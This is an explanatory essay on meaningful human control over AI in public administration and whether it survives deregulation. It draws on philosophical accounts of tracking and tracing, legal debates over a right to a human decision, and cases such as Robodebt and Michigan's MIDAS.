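# Meaningful human control over AI in government, and whether it is compatible with deregulation

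## Human control, government AI and deregulation: the basic ideas

Meaningful human control means that people can shape what an automated system does and answer for the results, rather than merely being present while it runs. It matters in government because public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to flag and score cases, draft text and make decisions, and most governments promise that people will stay in charge. Some of these governments are also deregulating AI by removing, loosening or postponing binding rules. Whether they can keep the promise while deregulating depends on what "control" and "deregulation" cover, and people use both words loosely.

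A hypothetical benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year. A model marks each claim "pay" or "refuse", and 95% of the marks match what the law entitles the claimant to. An official then signs, which turns the mark into a decision.

The model therefore marks 5,000 claims a year wrongly, and an official who signs everything lets all of those errors through. Overriding the model (departing from its output) at random would do more harm than good, since nineteen out of twenty overrides would replace a right answer with a wrong one. To improve on the model, the official has to find the one wrong mark in twenty. An official who works 7.5 hours a day for 220 days a year has 99,000 minutes to do this, or about one per claim. The 95% figure also doesn't show how many errors are wrong refusals, which may leave a family unable to pay the rent, and how many are wrong payments, which cost the public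 money and can come back to the claimant later as a debt.

Officially, a person decides every claim. If that person has no real chance of changing the outcome, the review is only nominal, and nobody can tell from the signed form whether the review was real.

### What the official might be signing

The difficulty of the official's job depends a good deal on the kind of system that produced the mark. Research on AI in government often overlooks this. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, found that many influential papers did not specify the system, or drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. The typology sorts government systems into five types by what each allows officials, auditors and citizens to do.

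The oldest type is a set of fixed rules that programmers write out in code. Several American states have run benefits eligibility this way, among them Florida with its ACCESS platform and Texas with TIERS. When these platforms failed, the usual cause was a rule that somebody had coded wrongly. Anyone with access can read such a rule, though reading it may not reveal what it does to real people: a rule that refuses anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral and may still shut out women who took maternity leave. In the benefits agency, a large share of the 5,000 errors could come from one bad line, and one repair would then fix them all. (Scholars dispute whether fixed rules deserve the name AI. A claimant who loses money to one has the same complaint either way.)

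Statistical systems learn their rules from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania adopted for child welfare, scores a family's risk of abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It uses logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted facts about a case, so auditors can see from the weights which facts raise a score. Rystrøm and colleagues call such a system a glass box. With a deep neural network, or a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote), even experts cannot follow the learned logic. Auditors have to test the system by watching how it behaves, and any explanation of a single refusal is an approximation.

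Language models that draft and summarise bring a further difficulty, because an outside company has usually trained them for general purposes and the agency controls neither the training nor the data. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched to help business owners with local rules, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. In a benefits office, a language model might condense a forty-page file into half a page for the official to read. If the summary leaves out a doctor's letter, it may have settled the claim without recommending that the official pay or refuse it. Asking the model for its reasons is a weak remedy, since its explanation may not reflect how it produced the output.

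Agents are systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions. An early example is Estonia's Bürokratt, which began as a hand-coded chatbot. Its developers are adding a language model that queries government databases on a citizen's behalf. An agent in the benefits agency could fetch earnings records, write to an employer and schedule the payment. It would take dozens of steps before the official saw anything. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore hold that governing agents means watching and constraining them while they run, more than judging finished outputs.

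### Control, oversight and the loop

Human oversight means monitoring an AI system, checking what it produces and correcting it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They measure its effectiveness by how much it makes harm rarer and less severe.

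Oversight in this sense is one means to human control, but it can succeed even where control fails. Suppose a weekly audit halves the number of wrong refusals in the benefits agency. The audit has reduced harm, but there may still be nobody in the agency who can change the model's objective or withdraw the model, and nobody who has to explain a refusal to the person who received it.

Oversight can also extend beyond single claims. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers. In the benefits agency, the official who corrects one claim would be doing real-time oversight. An analyst who notices over several months that the model refuses too many seasonal workers, and has it retrained, would be doing systemic oversight. A compliance officer who enforces the law or the contract with the supplier would be working at the third layer.

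Other writers define control and oversight differently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures taken before or during use to prevent failures, and "oversight" for review after the fact or for policy and governance work. They would class a hard limit in the software as control and an appeal to a human reviewer as oversight. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer on AI agents that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, counts meaningful control of a system's behaviour as one of four components of effective oversight. Manheim and Homewood reasonably worry that laws requiring "human oversight" without clarifying such distinctions will entrench vague or inconsistent interpretations. For government, the broad sense of control has one clear advantage, which is that it includes the decision to use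 a model in the first place. Managers and ministers make that decision, not the signing official.

Human control is also commonly described in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each decision, while a person on the loop supervises a process that otherwise runs by itself, and can step in. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, adds the case of humans off the loop, who have no part in the process. DiNapoli traces one definition of "in the loop" to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on weapons, which applied the term to robots that can select targets and use force only on a human command. The European Commission's expert group on AI used a weaker definition in its 2019 guidelines, which the law firm Kramer Levin summarised in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. It described human-in-the-loop as the *capability* to intervene in every decision cycle,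 which a system could provide even if nobody ever intervened. The group considered even this capability often impossible or undesirable.

An official on the loop can have more control than one in it, depending on time, information and authority, which neither term specifies. At the benefits agency, the official in the loop spends one minute on each of 100,000 claims. If the agency moved the same official on the loop, it could let the marks take effect and have the official review a random sample of 2,000 claims, with nearly fifty minutes for each. That sample would contain about 100 wrong marks. Most of the other 4,900 would stand, at least at first, and harm the people concerned. But the official would have time to work out why the model fails and, with the authority to suspend it, could prevent more errors than in a year of one-minute checks.

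Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, reach a similar view from military research at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They accept that the loop is a clear image but warn that it oversimplifies a complex set of relationships. Live supervision may fail because the system moves too fast, there are too many systems to watch, or people cannot take in the information. People then have to exercise control by setting limits in advance. Boardman and McNeish also report diplomats' growing concern with "nominal human control", where an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, and that person has too little time, understanding or power to affect what happens.

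### From weapons to welfare offices

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an aircraft that fired based on its own sensors, without referring to higher human authority, as only a small technical step away and potentially legal.

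The phrase "meaningful human control" entered circulation with *Killer Robots* (2013), which the British campaign group Article 36 published that April. *Killer Robots* argues that the adjective is needed because no one expects a weapon to operate without some human having set some parameters of its mission, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out almost nothing. Article 36 therefore listed the minimum requirements for control over an individual attack: the operator and planners need adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; a human operator must start the attack by a positive action; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to.

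The requirements on the list apply almost unchanged to the benefits agency. Officials sign 100,000 decisions a year, and each signature meets the requirement for a positive action. The agency meets the information requirement only if the official can find out within about a minute why the model marked a claim "refuse". A name on the form is a start, but accountability also requires that the named official has reasons for the decision and that someone is able to ask for them.

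The UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns soon used similar language, telling the Human Rights Council that people should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. Many states also came to favour the phrase. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, give several reasons: it left room for some autonomy in weapons where a ban would not, non-specialists could understand it, and it let diplomats avoid defining "autonomy". Its vagueness may also explain its broad appeal. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that people had begun to drop the end of the phrase, so it was no longer clear whether they wanted control over weapon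 systems, certain critical functions or each attack. The institute considered the phrase a way to approach the discussion, not a solution to the legal and moral problems.

The phrase spread from weapons to self-driving vehicles, care robots and decision-support software, on the reasoning that these systems also affect people's interests. Philosophers defined it more precisely through two conditions, tracking (the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts) and tracing (outcomes lead back to a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it). The phrase has since reached ordinary civil administration. In February 2025 the UK Government (2025) published its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, whose fourth principle for public bodies is "meaningful human control at the right stages". People are to validate high-risk decisions that AI influences. For services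 that must respond instantly, such as chatbots, departments should exercise control at other points by testing before launch, checking the live tool regularly, and giving users a way to report problems and prompt a human review. A later, shorter version from the UK Government is firmer in tone, stating that humans "must validate all high-risk decisions influenced by AI".

Article 36 wanted human control over every individual attack. The later British principle requires control at stages of a system's life, and over individual cases only where the risk is high. The benefits agency would therefore need human control over each refusal only if refusals count as high-risk.

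### What deregulation can mean

To call a measure deregulation settles very little about its effect on human control. Three questions help to classify it.

A deregulatory measure may reduce the duties of AI developers, of private users such as a bank that scores borrowers, or of public agencies. If developers no longer have to disclose test results, the benefits agency keeps all its duties, but its official may know less about where the 5,000 errors lie. If banks may score borrowers more freely, nothing changes in the agency. If the legislature excuses agencies from telling claimants that a model marked their claim, some claimants will never learn that they have something to challenge.

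It also matters what a deregulatory measure removes. It might remove a ban on refusals that no person has considered, a requirement that the agency assess the model's effects before launch, or a duty to publish how often officials override the model. A government can also weaken enforcement without changing the law, for example by halving a regulator's staff, and an agency that expects no inspection may take its remaining duties less seriously.

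Finally, governments can reduce regulation through repeal, delay, exemption or pre-emption. Repeal ends a duty. Delay keeps the duty in law but makes it start later, which may lead an agency to prepare early or, just as easily, to buy a non-compliant system while it still can. An exemption frees particular bodies or uses from a rule that still binds everyone else. Pre-emption, which arises in federal countries, means that national law displaces state law, sometimes without replacing it.

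Any combination of these answers is possible. Delaying developers' reporting duties by a year and repealing a ban on fully automated refusals are both deregulation, but a claimant would be unlikely to see them as the same kind of change.

Own-use rules, which a government sets for its own agencies' use of AI, should be considered separately from market regulation. Britain separates them, with five principles in a 2023 white paper for the regulators who supervise AI across all sectors and ten in the playbook for government organisations. Because a government sets own-use rules as an employer and a buyer, it can often introduce them by instruction, without a statute, and withdraw them just as quickly. The people affected also have less choice than customers, who can sometimes switch banks, whereas a benefits claimant must deal with one agency that has legal power over them. Administrative law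 in most democracies therefore requires public bodies to give reasons for consequential decisions, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, and this duty applies even without rules written for AI.

A government can therefore deregulate the market while tightening the rules on its own agencies, or do the reverse. The two sets of rules still interact when an agency buys its model from a private supplier, because the agency can pass on to its official only what the supplier discloses. The playbook suggests writing transparency requirements into contracts, which could secure some of the disclosure that market rules no longer require, provided the agency has the skill and bargaining power to insist on it.

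When a government removes, loosens or postpones rules on AI, can the people in a government agency still shape what its AI systems do and answer for the results? Which arrangements would let them do so with fewer rules?

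## What human control is meant to achieve

Davidovic (2023) argues in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* that a call for human control is incomplete until it states its purpose. Most discussions, in her view, ask who should exercise control and when, but not why, and so they end in generic descriptions. People may want human control over a benefits agency's model for different reasons. A finance minister may want a person to check it so that fewer wrong payments go out, a claimant may want to explain a gap in her work history to someone before she loses her income, and a judge may want to know who is responsible for the refusal. The purpose affects the system's design because it determines where in the system's life the human belongs (in development, procurement or deployment, or among the people affected) and what sort of explanation that human needs.

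### Five purposes

People often want human control for safety and precision, hoping that a human will catch mistakes and prevent harm. Davidovic thinks that evidence alone should decide the design of control for this purpose. A person should make the final decision if that gives the best results, but if results are best when people only decide whether to deploy the system, they should have control at that stage instead. Some systems, such as a ship's defences against a swarm of drones, may leave no room for a human check because they are useful only if they are fast. Explanations of the system can be modest. Some users only need to know how it usually fails, so that they know when not to trust it, while someone who moves a model to a new setting may need to know what data it learned from.

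When the purpose is responsibility and accountability, an institution has more freedom in how it assigns control. It can place control at various points in the system's life, and even an arbitrary assignment may be enough if it is clear. Accountability sometimes requires only that people can find out why the decision was A rather than B. Software such as LIME, which approximates the reasons behind a single output, may be enough to show this. Responsibility requires a person, since nobody can yet hold a machine responsible in any meaningful sense. That person probably needs enough explanation to form a justified belief about the output, because on some accounts their ignorance would otherwise excuse them.

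Human control meant to protect morality and dignity usually requires a human close to the individual decision. Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that a machine lacks the moral reasoning that could justify killing, and others that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity. Davidovic writes that, on most accounts of dignity, a human must be the final link in the chain. Legal responsibility doesn't require this, because under strict liability the law could treat a system's owner as the one in control even if the owner had no part in the strike. Davidovic sees similar concerns outside war, such as in end-of-life decisions and social services, and people might raise them even where safety and precision are not at stake.

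Democratic engagement and consent give the people affected by a system a share of control over it. They need to understand the process well enough to agree or object to it. For example, even if a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend has few false alarms, and these are equally common across racial groups, a prisoner may still want enough transparency to challenge their own score.

The last purpose is institutional stability, where the benefit comes from the appearance of control. For example, a human back-up in a self-driving vehicle might make no statistical difference to safety but be kept because pedestrians trust the vehicle more. Davidovic leaves open whether this is a good reason. A benefits agency would find it awkward to publish, since it would be admitting that its human review was deliberately nominal.

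A call for human control can have several purposes, and Davidovic asks only that people name the main ones. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025), she returns to the argument in discussing military policy, and holds that workable rules need a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can exert control.

### Nine roles

The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price find much the same omission in regulation. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they argue that policymakers who put a human in the loop rarely say what they want the human to do, so nobody can tell whether the human is helping. They identify nine roles that policymakers might have in mind, some of them disreputable.

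The most obvious role for human control is to correct decisions. A human may fix plain errors, adjust a sound general rule to unusual circumstances, or counteract bias. Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen without one. Its MIDAS system flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they didn't answer, it began to take their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap is not a clean measure of what reviewers added, and a 44% error rate is still too high for the reviewed cases to be a good example of human control. After a class action, the state committed to involving a human in every fraud determination.

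In a resilience role, the human takes over when the system breaks down, or stops it in an emergency. In a justificatory role, the human gives reasons that help the person affected accept a decision or contest it. A dignitary role is meant to show respect to people whom a machine would treat as mere data. An accountability role gives the law someone to hold liable, though this may be a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame without having had any power over the outcome. Humans can also add friction, slowing down a process whose speed could cause harm, or serve as an interface between the system and the public. A "warm body" is kept in the process to preserve a job. A "stand-in" is there to show that somebody has done something about automation, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins.

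Davidovic's list of purposes and the lawyers' list of roles largely agree. Safety and precision covers the corrective and resilience roles, and both lists include accountability and dignity. Democratic engagement overlaps with justification, since a claimant needs reasons to object, but it also requires giving people a say, which reasons alone don't do. Institutional stability corresponds roughly to the stand-in role. The friction, interface and warm-body roles have no real counterpart among Davidovic's purposes, perhaps because the lawyers listed the reasons humans end up in the loop, while she asked why anyone would demand human control.

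The power and information a human needs also depend on the role. To correct an error, a reviewer must have the power to change the result. To justify a decision, the reviewer needs insight into how the machine reached it, but no power to change it. A liability sponge needs only to be present. A law that requires "a human" without specifying the role can therefore be satisfied by someone who is merely present. One role can also be presented as another. A profession that wants to protect its jobs may argue that its members catch errors, and a legislature that accepts this may overlook the option of demanding a more accurate model.

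Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state the human's role in a system, or at least to require whoever designs or deploys it to do so. Developers and deployers who defend their statement well could receive lighter scrutiny, and those who refuse to give one could be fined. The lighter scrutiny might interest a deregulating government, which could supervise less in exchange for a commitment that outsiders can check.

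### The dispute over a right to a human decision

If the purpose of human control is to protect dignity, a claimant might have a right to a human decision no matter how accurate the model is. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Scholars disagree about whether such a right is justified.

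Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, appeals to individual justice, the notion that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. A statistical model can only generalise from earlier cases, so if individual justice matters, only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. Suppose a claimant quit her job without notice to care for her dying father. A model can score her as it scores others who quit without notice, and more data would only let it place her in a smaller group. Geddes, in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, draws a similar contrast between predictive algorithms, whose authority comes from insights about populations, and a legal tradition of trying to approximate the individual closely.

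According to an essay in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can feel what losing benefits would mean. The person who hears the case must also decide it, a principle the essay takes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Morgan v. United States*.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) rejects such a right. He points out that people choose every model's design and training data, so no decision is made without humans. The right therefore has to mean human judgment after the machine has classified someone, and he finds no general reason to require human judgment at that point.

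Huq starts from the premise that accuracy belongs to a system as a whole, so what matters is whether a flawed system classified the claimant, not whether it erred in her case. He then argues that machines often make fewer errors than humans on tasks both can do, and that reviewers can add errors of their own, as probation officers did when they overrode risk scores. Human review doesn't reliably protect dignity either. In a mass benefits system, a claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who judges her in minutes and may simply dislike her. Finally, an agency that spends its money on reviewing individual cases has less left for testing and repairing the model. Huq would therefore give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which includes due process, privacy and equality. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you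 wrong* presents this as a right to be treated by a sound instrument, not a right to a correct result.

The hardest case for this view, which Huq discusses at length, is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was seeking federal housing assistance. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a right to human review would not go only to people like her. Wealth, knowledge and social class would probably predict who appeals. Some people would appeal with false stories that a reviewer could not easily detect, and if they succeeded, they would take money from people in need. The law on benefits also often fixes in advance which facts count, so a claimant's other reasons could not change the outcome.

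That last point is enough to reject pleas for an exception, but it doesn't address the Taylor case, where the check had a relevant fact wrong. A claimant may be the only person with the document that corrects such an error. The evidence on overrides is also a poor guide to benefits decisions, because it mostly concerns forecasts of reoffending, which no document could settle. Eligibility for benefits depends largely on facts that already exist. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object more fundamentally that automation relies too much on what is easy to quantify and so changes the nature of the decision. If they are right, human and machine error rates are not directly comparable, because they measure performance on different decisions.

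The argument from individual justice is weaker when officials are rushed. An official with a minute per claim sorts people by type, much as an algorithm does, so having a human decide does not guarantee individual judgment. Crootof and colleagues warn that if reviewers tailor every case, people lose the fairness of having like cases treated alike. Solove and Matsumi doubt automation, but even they accept that humans often perform badly when they review algorithmic output.

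*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) takes a middle position, arguing that whether a data-driven rule respects a person's right to be an exception depends on how individualised and uncertain the rule is and how much harm it could do. In the benefits agency, the case for individual attention would be strong if a file were unusual and a refusal could cost a family its home, but not if the decision were a tiny adjustment to a routine award.

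The disagreement over benefits is narrower than it looks. An accurate model and a good way to correct records would give a claimant most of what she needs when eligibility depends on whether her savings fall below a limit. But if it depends on whether she had good reason to leave her job, the case for a human is strong even on Huq's terms, since he would keep machines away from ethical or morally charged judgments.

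### One official, several purposes

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that people can reliably do what such policies ask of them. If the official in the benefits agency did learn to find most of the 5,000 wrong marks with the one-minute check, more claimants would get the right decision, but none would get a hearing. The agency would not have listened to the people it correctly refused, either. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, points out that other humans matter besides the operator. The person affected may not know that AI played a part, and needs notice, reasons, a way to challenge the decision and redress.

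If the official held 45-minute hearings instead, the 99,000 working minutes in a year would allow 2,200 of them. If the model refused 20,000 claims, that would cover about one refusal in nine. Hearings would also miss many errors. Claimants whom the agency has wrongly paid have little reason to ask for one. Suppose also that the model misreads irregular earnings and wrongly refuses 1,000 seasonal workers, of whom 50 appeal. The official could correct all 50 decisions over the year, each on its own facts, without noticing that the errors share a cause, and the other 950 workers would get nothing.

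The random audit of 2,000 claims would be more likely to find such a fault. It would include about 20 of the seasonal workers, which might be enough for an attentive official to see the pattern. But it would take up the official's whole year and, again, give nobody a hearing.

Some purposes of human control require someone other than the official who reviews each case. A manager who approved the model, knows its error rates and can withdraw it is a better candidate for responsibility than an official who had a minute to read the file, and who may otherwise absorb the liability. Democratic engagement would mean asking claimants about the model before the agency buys it, and therefore before any case reaches a reviewer. The purpose of adding friction conflicts with fast review. If review is useful because it delays a refusal long enough for a missing document to arrive, a manager who speeds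 it up removes the benefit.

A deregulatory measure can therefore defeat one purpose of control and leave another intact. If a legislature abolishes the hearing, claimants lose their say, although the audit can continue and wrong refusals may even become rarer. Claimants keep their hearings if the legislature abolishes the audit instead, but the fault that affects seasonal workers may go unnoticed for years. In either case, the agency could still truthfully say that a person takes part in its decisions.

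## When a system counts as under human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to work out what control requires beyond a person's presence. They wrote mainly about weapons and self-driving cars but meant their account to cover automated decisions in general.

### Guidance control

The account starts from the free will debate about how people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes in their genes, brains and upbringing. Libertarians about free will answer that people have a special power to escape those causes. On that view, responsibility may seem to disappear when a machine makes the decision, since a machine has no such power. Compatibilists think people can be responsible without escaping those causes, because responsibility depends on the kind of process that led to the action. That process could include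 a machine.

The compatibilists Fischer and Ravizza, in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, say that a responsible person has "guidance control" over the action. The process behind the action must respond to reasons, so that in a fair range of circumstances a strong reason to act differently would have changed what the person did. An agoraphobe fails this requirement if she sees someone in trouble across the street and knows she ought to help but cannot make herself go outside. The process must also be the person's own. Someone who acts under brainwashing fails this second requirement because the reasons she responds to are somebody else's, even though she may react sensibly to her surroundings.

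A person can own a process without carrying out every step of it. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter knows she left the choice to chance, and can't blame the coin when others complain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go further and count machines as part of the process through which people act. We can then ask whether a benefits agency and its model together respond to the right reasons, and whether anybody owns the result. Tracking is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version of responding to reasons, and tracing is their version of ownership.

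### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, and people can verify that it does. To explain "responds", Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer is watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final. While she is making coffee, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same two men. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the title, and turns off the television, sure that he has won. Play later resumes, and Federer wins. Her belief was true and she had good grounds for it, but she didn't know it, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

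Nozick's test therefore concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different. A benefits model passes it if two statements are true:

- If the claimant were not entitled, the model would not mark the claim "pay".
- If the claimant were entitled, the model would mark the claim "pay".

A good record on past cases doesn't establish either statement. One image classifier seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly, but it was only detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits model that is right 95% of the time may have learned a similar shortcut, such as treating irregular earnings as a sign of ineligibility. It would then decide most claims correctly but refuse seasonal workers for a reason unrelated to their legal entitlement.

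Tracking allows for some error, so statistical systems can qualify, but people have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. The system's behaviour must also change when the reasons do. If the legislature decides that people who leave work to nurse a dying parent may claim, the model has to stop refusing them. An agency can make tracking easier by narrowing what the system has to deal with. It could send every claim with irregular earnings to its staff, just as a self-driving car that handles cyclists badly can be given a separate lane.

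### Tracing

Tracing explains why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash she was too drunk to avoid. Her responsibility goes back to her choice to drink, knowing she would drive. If somebody had drugged her tea, that person would be responsible instead.

Responsibility for what an automated system does can usually be traced to several people. A pilot ought to check before take-off that the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let him do what he should in an emergency. But he can check only so much himself and has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed and he had no way of knowing, that person is responsible. Designers ought to build systems that users can check in this way.

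Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

The two kinds of understanding can easily be split between different people. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. A benefits agency would have the same problem if its supplier knew that the model processed irregular earnings incorrectly and assumed that the agency would check, while the manager responsible for the model believed it was sound. If the model then harmed someone, nobody could fairly be held responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility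 gap. Tracing is meant to prevent both the harm and the gap by ensuring that somebody is able and motivated to act in time.

### Control without approving each decision

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide shortly before every attack. Roorda argued in reply that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedures can control such a weapon even if no human takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control an outcome from a distance in time and space. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander may complete every step without understanding the weapon.

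By this standard, a manager who keeps the model away from the claims it gets wrong contributes more to human control, even if she never opens a file, than the official who signs every mark. But the account is about responsibility, and it doesn't help a claimant who wants someone to hear her case.

### Whose reasons a system should track

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the reasons that matter must be human, but not whose they must be. They could be those of an operator, a designer or a legislature, and they don't have to be good reasons. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and it does what she wants, the weapon is under meaningful human control and she is guilty of the unlawful attack.

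Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" is ambiguous here. A motivating reason is the belief and desire that move someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Alida takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it is going to stay dry, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Researchers who tried to put tracking into practice had mostly written about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, and his argument draws on guidance control. An addict reliably acts on her desires, but she lacks control because she can't respond to the facts that count against taking the drug. Similarly, a system that reliably carries out an official's intentions may be out of control if it can't respond to the facts that count against its actions.

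His reading also creates a difficulty. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If the hardship that a wrong refusal causes is a reason for anybody to prevent it, then the designer, the manager and the minister all share that reason. Knowing that a system tracks it therefore doesn't help us identify which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the account can reject such moral theories, which would be a drawback because many people hold them. They can go back to motivating reasons and give up the support of the philosophy of responsibility. Or they can use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and use tracking only to determine whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts. He finds this last option the most plausible.

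It also suits public administration, because most agencies already separate the question of whether a model follows benefits law from the question of who answers for it when it doesn't. People may still disagree about which reasons are relevant, but for a benefits decision the statute settles much of that question.

### Four properties for designers

Engineers can't build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) therefore derives four properties that are more practical, using self-driving cars and automated job interviews as test cases.

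The system should have an explicit moral operating domain, meaning the situations in which it ought to operate, and stay inside it. Makers of self-driving cars already specify the roads and conditions in which a car can drive itself, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add these moral limits. A benefits model can score a claim from someone who left work to care for a dying parent, but the agency still has to decide whether a model should score such claims.

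People and the system should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In hiring, an employer and an applicant may understand "teamwork" differently, and a program may score something different from what either has in mind. The employer will then misread the scores even if the program works as designed.

Another property concerns the balance between what people can do and what they answer for. A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability, so that

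ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

The official with a minute per claim has the authority to override any mark and is responsible for every signature, but can assess only a few of the files. More time or fewer claims would help, but more authority would not.

Finally, explicit links should connect what the system does to the people whose decisions led to it. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. People also have to log their decisions, so that someone investigating a harmful outcome can readily find the ones that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may require more than the original tracing condition did.

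They consider the four properties necessary but not sufficient. Each property is a matter of degree, and they give no general threshold for how much is enough. Three years later, Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, still found too little explicit guidance for applying the concept. He reports progress with automated driving, where he and others proposed a method that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. A similar score for a benefits agency would be harder to produce, because no one operates the system directly as a driver does, and the people involved include suppliers, managers, ministers and tribunals.

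Opaque systems that learn from data are even harder to verify, because the agency must test a new case to find out what they would do. It could spread a refused seasonal worker's earnings evenly over the year in the file and see whether the mark changes. If it does, and the timing is legally irrelevant, the model is tracking the wrong thing. This applies Nozick's test, but it finds only the faults that somebody thought to look for, and the agency must repeat it if the model keeps learning. The tracing condition is easier to meet, since it requires someone who understands the system's capabilities and effects, and a person can know how a model tends to fail without knowing how it calculates. Learned models can therefore meet both conditions, but an agency will seldom be able to prove that a particular model does.

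### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a system can be outside human control even if it does not learn. The Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme was meant to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

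Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, and the department compared these reports with tax office data, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains. The tax data covered longer periods, so the scheme spread a person's income evenly over the year and treated the average as their fortnightly earnings. If the average exceeded their reported income, the difference became the basis for a debt.

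Suppose a student earns $1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual income of $15,600 averages $600 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight (a simplified rule), she appears to have been overpaid $200 in each of the 13 fortnights and is billed $2,600, although she owes nothing. The same method can miss real overpayments. A claimant who hid earnings of $2,600 in a single fortnight would average $100 a fortnight, below the $200 threshold, so averaging alone would not reveal the debt.

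Averaging income gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year. But many benefit recipients have irregular work, and students' earnings fit the tax year especially badly because it doesn't match the academic year, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. The article draws on an expert report for the Royal Commission that found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

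A mismatch between two records can be a good reason for an official to ask what happened. Robodebt cut back this human investigation and calculated overpayments automatically for many people, as Austaxpolicy describes. The lost safeguard was the inquiry into what a person had earned in each fortnight. Restoring a human signature would not have repaired the scheme, because an official who saw only the average and the reported income could not have told a false debt from a real one. A fully automatic system that obtained the fortnightly earnings would have done better than an official who lacked them.

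Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

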